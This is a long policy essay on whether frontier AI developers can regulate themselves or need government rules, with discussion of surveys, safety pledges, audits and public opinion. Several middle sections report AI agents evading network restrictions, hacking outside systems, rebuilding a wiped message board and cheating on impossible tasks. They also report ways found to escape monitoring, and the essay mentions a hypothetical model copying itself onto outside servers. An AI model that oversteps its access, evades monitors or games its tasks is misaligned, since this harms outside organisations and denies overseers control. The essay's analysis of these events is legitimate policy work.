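This argument assumes that a very large harm is likely enough to be worth preventing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of expert opinion on how likely such harm is. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the following five years.

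If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Their average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%, and the one for competitive racing fell from 16.6% to about 7%. No risk fell below 5%. The experts also judged that users and the general public were the most exposed to these risks, while general-purpose AI developers and governments were the most responsible for addressing them. That supports the premise about outsiders, at least as expert opinion.

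A catastrophe in this study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths amount to a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November alone. An expert who answered 20% may have been imagining an extremely expensive cyberattack that killed nobody. The outcomes are also probably correlated, and the study did not ask for the chance that at least one would occur, so 18 risks of 10% do not add up to near certainty.

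The panel may also lean toward alarm. Some members volunteered, and members rated the severity only of risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance that AI causes a disaster killing around 800 million people by 2030 have ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's figures measure something so different that both sets could be right. The forecasters' records don't show whose estimates are better, since nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

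The argument holds even if its estimates are off by a good deal. In the worked example, the $30 billion precaution is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.3 percentage points, but it is worthwhile for the firm only if the reduction exceeds 6 points. If the reduction is between 0.3 and 6 points, the firm declines a precaution that society should want.

The conclusion changes if the spending lowers the risk by less than 0.3 percentage points. If the chance of disaster were only 0.1%, eliminating it would be worth $10 billion, and a law that forced the firm to spend $30 billion would waste most of the money. Because the firm undercounts the harm at every level of risk, there is a case for some intervention even when estimates of the risk are very uncertain. But to justify a particular costly rule, a legislature needs at least a rough idea of the probability.

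### Customers, reputation and ordinary accidents

Companies already have commercial reasons to make their products safe. Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt third parties, and small, frequent accidents from large, rare ones. Customers are good at punishing companies for small, frequent accidents that hurt them. When a chatbot presents invented claims as fact, buyers notice, and banks hesitate to use it for important work. Any developer that solved this problem would win a great deal of business, so regulators don't need to order developers to try. This pressure is weaker where buyers can't judge how safe a product is, and according to the research Trout reviews, reputation does less to keep companies careful as competition increases.

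Pressure from customers fails almost completely to prevent rare disasters that strike third parties. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself onto outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. No customer had bought the model or would have paid extra for the precautions that could have stopped it. Trout also cites a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer of them said "much more" when the question listed biased AI as an example, which Trout takes as a sign that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular. The wording of one question is weak evidence for that, though the result fits the theory.

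A major accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did for American nuclear power. Every developer therefore has some reason to prevent one. But this incentive, like the others, is weakened because each developer would suffer only part of the damage. It would also be strongest only after the first disaster.

The argument is much weaker for ordinary accidents, even when outsiders are the victims. If a model reproduces copyrighted text and a court awards $200 million, a firm worth $500 billion can pay in full. If the firm expects to be caught, it has to take the whole cost into account beforehand. The richest developers could also pay for many of the Delphi study's financial catastrophes. Inability to pay becomes a serious problem only when the harm approaches the company's value, which is now a trillion dollars or more for the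 leading developers.

Harms on a much smaller scale can also go uncompensated. If AI-generated text gradually makes people distrust what they read online, each victim loses a little. The developers could afford to compensate them, but nobody can prove which company's model was responsible or how much each company owes. A safety plan to prevent mass casualties would not address this kind of harm.

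## Whether the companies restrain themselves

If developers already take enough care on their own, the state has little reason to step in to prevent harm to outsiders. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules, check whether they follow them and decide what happens when they don't. Outsiders can take part, for instance as auditors hired by a company, and a government can ask for the rules, as long as it can't enforce them.

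An accident alone doesn't prove that self-regulation has failed, since airlines and banks have accidents under heavy regulation. A fairer test is whether companies make promises precise enough to break, keep them when that costs money, and let outsiders check. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks for more concrete evidence: the name of the person who owns a decision, the date an arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop a system, which someone must have already used or tested. It would accept an honest statement that nobody has stopped anything yet. It considers the number of decisions that changed after someone objected the most informative figure.

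### Scoring the pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangers, guarding them against theft and reporting on their limitations, and were to last until regulations covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

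The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public document. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and a company with strong security has a reason not to describe it. The true rate of compliance could therefore be well above 53%. It is still a bad sign that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders could not tell whether they had complied. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, which were often vague and included no way to monitor compliance.

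Later pledges have a similar defect. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 companies published safety frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, as might be expected in a young field. The more serious problem was that the wording often made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

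For the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three earned a B+ or B- for sharing information, but no company did better than a C- on existential safety, which concerns keeping control of far more capable systems.

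These grades are more useful for comparing companies than as absolute marks. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers are known to share that concern, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain their low grades. Mistral also objects that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own controls. Still, Wang and colleagues also found the leading developers ahead of the rest. If that is right, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss some of the companies with the weakest safety practices.

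### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic has explained its decision in the most detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework of this kind and relied on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for instance, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

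Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but often it couldn't tell. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that such thresholds would move governments to act, but federal politics had turned toward competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve. The research organization RAND, for example, considered security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

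Competition was the other reason. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old pledge was weaker than many readers assumed. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival that was passing or about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's concern that the policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Ball and Ramakrishnan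 had the same worry about laws triggered by dangerous abilities.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. It requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

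In November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision and accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Over 1,000 people signed within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatures are evidence of the signers' opinions, not of Anthropic's conduct. The statement is also compatible with Anthropic's first place in the index, since the top grade was only a C+.

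The policy led Anthropic to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons and to activate the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later made such documents compulsory. But those safeguards were manageable for the company, as Anthropic itself says. It withdrew the harder promise, to pause, before the conditions for a pause were met, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

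Its explanation, like Gan's model, also supports the premise that competition puts a careful developer at a disadvantage. This argument deserves some suspicion, because a company that wants to keep selling has a strong motive to believe it. But Williams and Freund point out that a developer that accepts the argument should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legislation to control the pace of frontier development.

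### What the companies disclosed, and when

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a UN scientific panel, write that engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

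According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one of OpenAI's security engineers told a conference that staff discovered a second breakout only because Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. OpenAI could not have concealed that incident, but it stayed quiet about another. Its agents had reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum, and OpenAI knew for weeks before researchers documented the edits and Reuters reported the story. OpenAI explained that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) then reported new data linking the agents to more websites. OpenAI had acknowledged that other sites were affected, but had published details only of the attack on Hugging Face.

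By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June (Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, when the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A New York Times report alleged that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems (summarized in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

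After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for similar cases. It found three, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside contractor's test environment and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

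Defenders of self-regulation can fairly point out that no law compelled Anthropic to read through its old transcripts, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing details that competitors and regulators could use against them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes reports that other developers can learn from, because they traced many of the problems to small operational mistakes and to impossible tasks that led agents to cheat.

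But the record is mostly what the companies chose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes 24 agent incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably published more in the documents METR searched, since its agents are unlikely to misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. A developer that publishes nothing would look perfectly safe on such a list. Voluntary disclosure therefore does some harm to a company's reputation, which gives it a reason to disclose less.

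The German case shows that OpenAI's early disclosures were incomplete. We can't tell from it how incomplete they were, because journalists have little reason to write about incidents that a company has already announced. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events.

### When outsiders get inside

METR has produced better evidence by examining material that the public can't see. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities, rather than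 to safeguards or training. It thought Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding affects how far disclosure can be trusted. Anthropic's public version was more reassuring on this point than the full evidence, even though the company had the best grade for sharing information. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR access and let it publish an unflattering review.

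OpenAI allowed something similar when it let two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spend three weeks testing how it monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when the tests began (METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to count results like this, in which an internal practice changes after outsiders challenge it. The change required no law, though OpenAI could have refused to let the researchers in.

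OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the same month. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

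The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, including some that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But under self-regulation, the company that employs the critics also investigates them and decides whether they broke the rules, so even a justified dismissal can frighten their colleagues. Rosenbacke and colleagues call for something like the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished.

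### Holding back models and findings

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of its skill at hacking. It gave selected organizations, including big technology companies and banks, access to find and repair flaws in their software, and added 150 more organizations in early June, as Fortune (2026) reported. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The caution therefore had a factual basis, and it probably cost Anthropic some revenue. On June 9 the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

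More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses that their AI systems had found, and the National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptographic standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The agency had reportedly also asked them to pause their cryptography research, but the statement did not announce a pause.

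The companies showed real restraint in both cases, but their sacrifices were limited. Anthropic delayed a general release by about two months, and keeping an attack method secret loses little revenue and avoids a great deal of blame. The companies restricted who could use a model or see a result, but they didn't slow the work that produces more capable models. Models of an AI race predict that a company acting alone will find restraint hardest in that work.

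### The White House accord

The Trump administration responded to the summer's incidents with more self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, NVIDIA, Meta and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Developers should have controls that monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved.

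The accord creates no new legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei, who also signed, called it only "a start", according to Basu. A separate executive order from June, also voluntary, asks developers to give the government early access to their most capable models.

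Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its first cases concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility," but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting. One vice chair is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other problems. That could shorten the delays seen in the summer, even if the public sees none of the reports.

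On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline and no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies must monitor "critical areas", which nobody has yet fully defined, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026).

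These promises are better than those of 2023 because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to judge how reliable the audit is. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, and the standards due in January are the company's own. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law prescribes the accounting rules and punishes false accounts. If a safety auditor finds that a developer's controls don't work, the accord leaves it to the developer's board to fix them, and the developer can release the model in the meantime.

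## Who is entitled to decide

Suppose a frontier developer takes every reasonable precaution and then releases AI systems that do most of the world's paid work within ten years. Nobody dies, and the average person ends up richer. Many people would still object that nobody had asked them. Their objection is about who had the right to make the decision, so better safety testing would not answer it.

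The argument behind the complaint has four premises:

1. Building AI far more capable than people would change everyone's life, perhaps irreversibly.
2. People have a right to a say in decisions that affect them so deeply.
3. Buying a product does not count as consent to its wider effects.
4. Elected government is the available means of giving people a say.

The premise about buying is the easiest to defend. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot agrees to pay for it and put up with its mistakes. That person has expressed no view on whether the company should build a successor that could replace a whole profession, and the neighbors have agreed to nothing. Customers could stop the companies if they all stopped paying, but one person who refuses to pay changes nothing and may lose work to colleagues who use AI. Anthropic's legal duty to the people it affects doesn't give them a say either, because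 they can't vote its directors out.

The argument gives weaker support to decisions by an elected government. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a US law would move the decision from a few executives to officials whom the other 96% did not choose. An elected government may also decide to leave the companies alone. President Trump, who won an election, has put AI development at the center of his economic agenda and prefers voluntary measures. The argument therefore shows at most that an elected body should make the choice openly and remain able to change it, not that rules should be strict.

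A presidential election is a crude way to settle such a question, because voters choose a candidate for many reasons. Congress may now take it up more directly. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), House members from both parties are forming a group on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint House-Senate committee, modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

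### Inventions nobody voted on

If people had a right to a say in everything that deeply affects them, much ordinary progress would have been illegitimate. No electorate approved the car before companies sold it, and governments wrote traffic laws as cars came into use. Cars reshaped cities and have killed tens of millions of people, yet few would argue that Henry Ford needed the public's permission to sell them.

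A public veto would sometimes have done harm. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives until the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1965, five years after federal regulators approved the pill. The pill changed marriage and work even for people who never took it, but it did so through other people's choices about their own bodies, which a majority has no right to control. The premise therefore has to exclude effects that reach people only through other people's private choices.

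Leaded gasoline is a better precedent for the argument. American companies began selling it in 1923 because it made engines run better, and people breathed the lead whether or not they drove. Regulators began to phase it out only in the 1970s. The public got its say about fifty years late, but its decision could still take effect because leaded gasoline had not taken away anyone's power to ban it.

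If AI systems came to run companies, armies and ministries, and people could no longer take back control, no later legislature could undo the change. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the changes from advanced AI may be "so profound as to require democratic consent". The public could also take part in an identifiable decision, because a handful of executives can decide to train a much more capable model, whereas cars spread through millions of separate purchases over decades. But the case for asking the public first depends on the change being hard to reverse. If AI turns out to be more like electricity, legislatures can regulate it afterwards, as they did with cars.

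### Whether Amodei should set the pace

Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" called for slower development, with outside evaluators working inside every frontier developer, common rules for developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting Amodei or the rest of the industry design the rules. Karpf, who studies politics and the media, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also thinks that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

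Karpf concentrates on the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But the government requires those supervisors and backs them with heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay Anthropic's evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the employees working beside them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

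This is too pessimistic about what outsiders can find, as METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI showed, though METR needed both companies' permission. The legislation Amodei has since proposed also addresses part of the complaint about self-regulation.

Most of Karpf's case rests on conflicts of interest, but the argument from consent applies even without them. A chief executive with no shares and perfect judgment would still have no mandate to choose the pace of AI development for everyone else. Amodei can propose a pace, as any citizen can, and Congress can adopt it without giving him the right to decide.

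### What Americans tell pollsters

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late September survey of 1,202 US adults. It found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is stronger evidence of support than a simple yes to regulation would be. Respondents also said, by 74% to 24%, that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

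Support for a halt depends heavily on what other options a survey offers. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American companies should do, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. The surveys took place a year apart and worded their questions differently, but many people who accept a pause when a pollster offers one probably want something milder.

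Fewer polls cover who should decide. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose failed run for Congress the AI industry opposed. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Very few people would side with billionaires on any subject, so a question worded that way would heavily favor the public.

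The Future of Life Institute's respondents, who had more choices, ranked the companies fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that people most trusted independent experts, outside government and the industry, to regulate AI. Two-thirds wanted more regulation, including 61% of Republicans. Yet 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

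These answers complicate the premise about elected government, because many Americans seem to want binding rules but would rather leave them to experts than politicians. A legislature could partly meet this preference by creating an independent agency, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1974. Experts would make the detailed decisions, and voters would keep indirect power over the agency's budget and mandate.

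It is also hard to know how firmly people hold these views. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. In the survey for Bores's group, AI came last of 13 issues. People may not quite believe their own answers, or they may doubt that politicians can help. Some also agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, used agree-or-disagree questions and found that 82% thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it was controllable. Actual support may be lower, but it would have to fall by more than 30 points to lose its majority.

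Ill-informed opinion is a poor guide to what the rules should contain, but that is a weaker reason to deny people any say. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding surgery, and a voter can choose a representative who hires AI experts. The harder problem for the argument is that nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, so it can't show what most of the people affected by AI would accept. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, mostly covers North America and Europe and cautions against generalizing because attitudes can vary a great deal between regions.

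### Why the state may be more dangerous

Unlike a company, a government can arrest people, collect taxes and command an army. Its citizens also can't easily leave, whereas a company's customers can usually go to a rival. The need for soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out orders has limited even brutal governments, because some of those people refuse. A ruler with AI systems that did the same work would need much less cooperation, and could monitor everyone, identify opponents early and ignore a strike by officials. An electorate that gave the state control of advanced AI might never be able to withhold its consent again.

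Majorities can also consent to the mistreatment of minorities, and a capable AI system would make that mistreatment easier. The public seems to take the danger from human users seriously. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The question didn't separate governments from criminals, so the result only loosely supports this reply.

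Leaving AI in private hands doesn't reliably keep power dispersed. Karpf notes that Anthropic has spoken of a $30 trillion addressable market, roughly the size of the American economy. That figure is an upper limit on sales, not a forecast, but a company that captured even a tenth of it would have several times the revenue of any company today. A government that depended on such a company's systems would find it hard to punish. Competition between developers helps prevent this only while none of them gets far ahead.

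The danger from the state also depends on what powers it receives. A regulator can delay a release without having a copy of the model or the right to run it. It could still abuse its position, for instance by approving models only from companies that help the ruling party. Published criteria and appeals to independent courts reduce that risk, but they would do much less to restrain a government that already owned and operated the most capable systems.

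### Public ownership and the allied partnership

Public ownership answers the complaint about consent most directly, because it gives governments a say in whether to train a model. A public wealth fund is the simplest version. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a July survey in which 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to such a fund. Cawley (2026), in *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, reports what appears to be the same result but describes the respondents as US employees, who are not a cross-section of all Americans.

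A fund whose shares carried no votes would spread the profits but give the public no say. If half the votes came with the shares, whoever appointed the fund's managers would more or less control the companies. At their valuations in late 2026, half of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $1.4 trillion. Belfield thinks full nationalization is very unlikely, because the state would have to either pay market price or seize the companies and face strong legal and political resistance.

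Belfield instead proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and leading companies. The allies could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some members of the European Union. The companies could include the main developers, NVIDIA, and two firms essential to making advanced chips, ASML of the Netherlands and TSMC of Taiwan. Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter program, in which the US leads, allies contribute money in return for different levels of access, and private contractors do much of the work.

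The partners would first agree on funding, structure and locations, and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips. They would then build a computing cluster and train one frontier model as a pilot, with risk assessments throughout. If the pilot went well, they would invest in larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Governments would probably borrow their share of the money, while companies and large investors would supply the rest and earn a return. Users in member countries could use the model through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country could run copies.

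Members would share control less equally than the word "partnership" implies. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, because voting among members could lead to deadlock or leave Washington outvoted. Allies and companies would have the right to hear about decisions and object, and they could withdraw. The threat of withdrawal has some force because America depends on allies for chips, but it is limited by several of those allies' reliance on American defense.

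Belfield compares this partnership with private companies and with a project run by one country, ranking them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

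The rankings are Belfield's own judgments, offered as a contribution to an open debate. They still support part of the case against the state, because they rank a national project worse than private companies on misuse. Belfield expects an allied project to do better because several governments and companies would have to know what was going on, which would make it hard for a leader to start a secret training run or turn the system against domestic opponents. The Manhattan Project had no such check, and its leaders hid its funding from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice president.

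Every additional partner gives spies another opportunity. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen working on the Manhattan Project. Guarding against spies requires strict secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and Belfield blames secrecy for some of the false alarms that drove the Cold War arms race. Belfield suggests protecting whistleblowers and giving Congress and the courts strong powers of oversight. Delays and cost overruns are another risk, and the F-35 program is notorious for both.

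The financial case for a partnership between governments and AI companies has weakened since 2024. Belfield expected frontier computing to need hundreds of billions of dollars, enough that a company would be risking its survival on the investment, and saw sharing that cost as a major reason for a partnership. Private investors have since proved very willing to pay. Governments can still offer land, energy permits and protection from foreign spies, but the companies need government money less and so have less reason to give up control.

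The plan's last steps also make its safeguards more important. Governments might eventually bring in the remaining projects by temporarily allowing chipmakers to sell their best chips only to the partnership. That would end the race between members, but it would leave no independent developer to expose the partnership's mistakes or offer an alternative if Washington misused the technology. People outside the member countries, who are most of the world, would still have no vote on these decisions.

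## Whether government would do better

Even if companies take too little care with other people's safety, a government might not do better. The economist Harold Demsetz complained in 1969 that colleagues kept comparing real markets with ideal governments, which he called the "nirvana" approach. A fair comparison would weigh developers' actual conduct against the rules that a real legislature would pass and a real agency would enforce. Even a government that never abused its power might write poorly informed rules, let the companies shape them, make useful work too expensive or help China overtake the United States.

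### What regulators don't know

Officials know less about frontier models than the people who build them. The models also change within months, while a statute can take years to pass or amend. Opponents of regulation conclude that the rules will burden harmless work and miss dangerous work, which could be worse than having no rules.

This complaint is at least as old as President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* describes critics who thought any such threshold was arbitrary. They preferred to spread the technology widely and strengthen defenses wherever AI could help an attacker. The critics were right that the threshold would become outdated, as OpenAI's o1 showed within a year.

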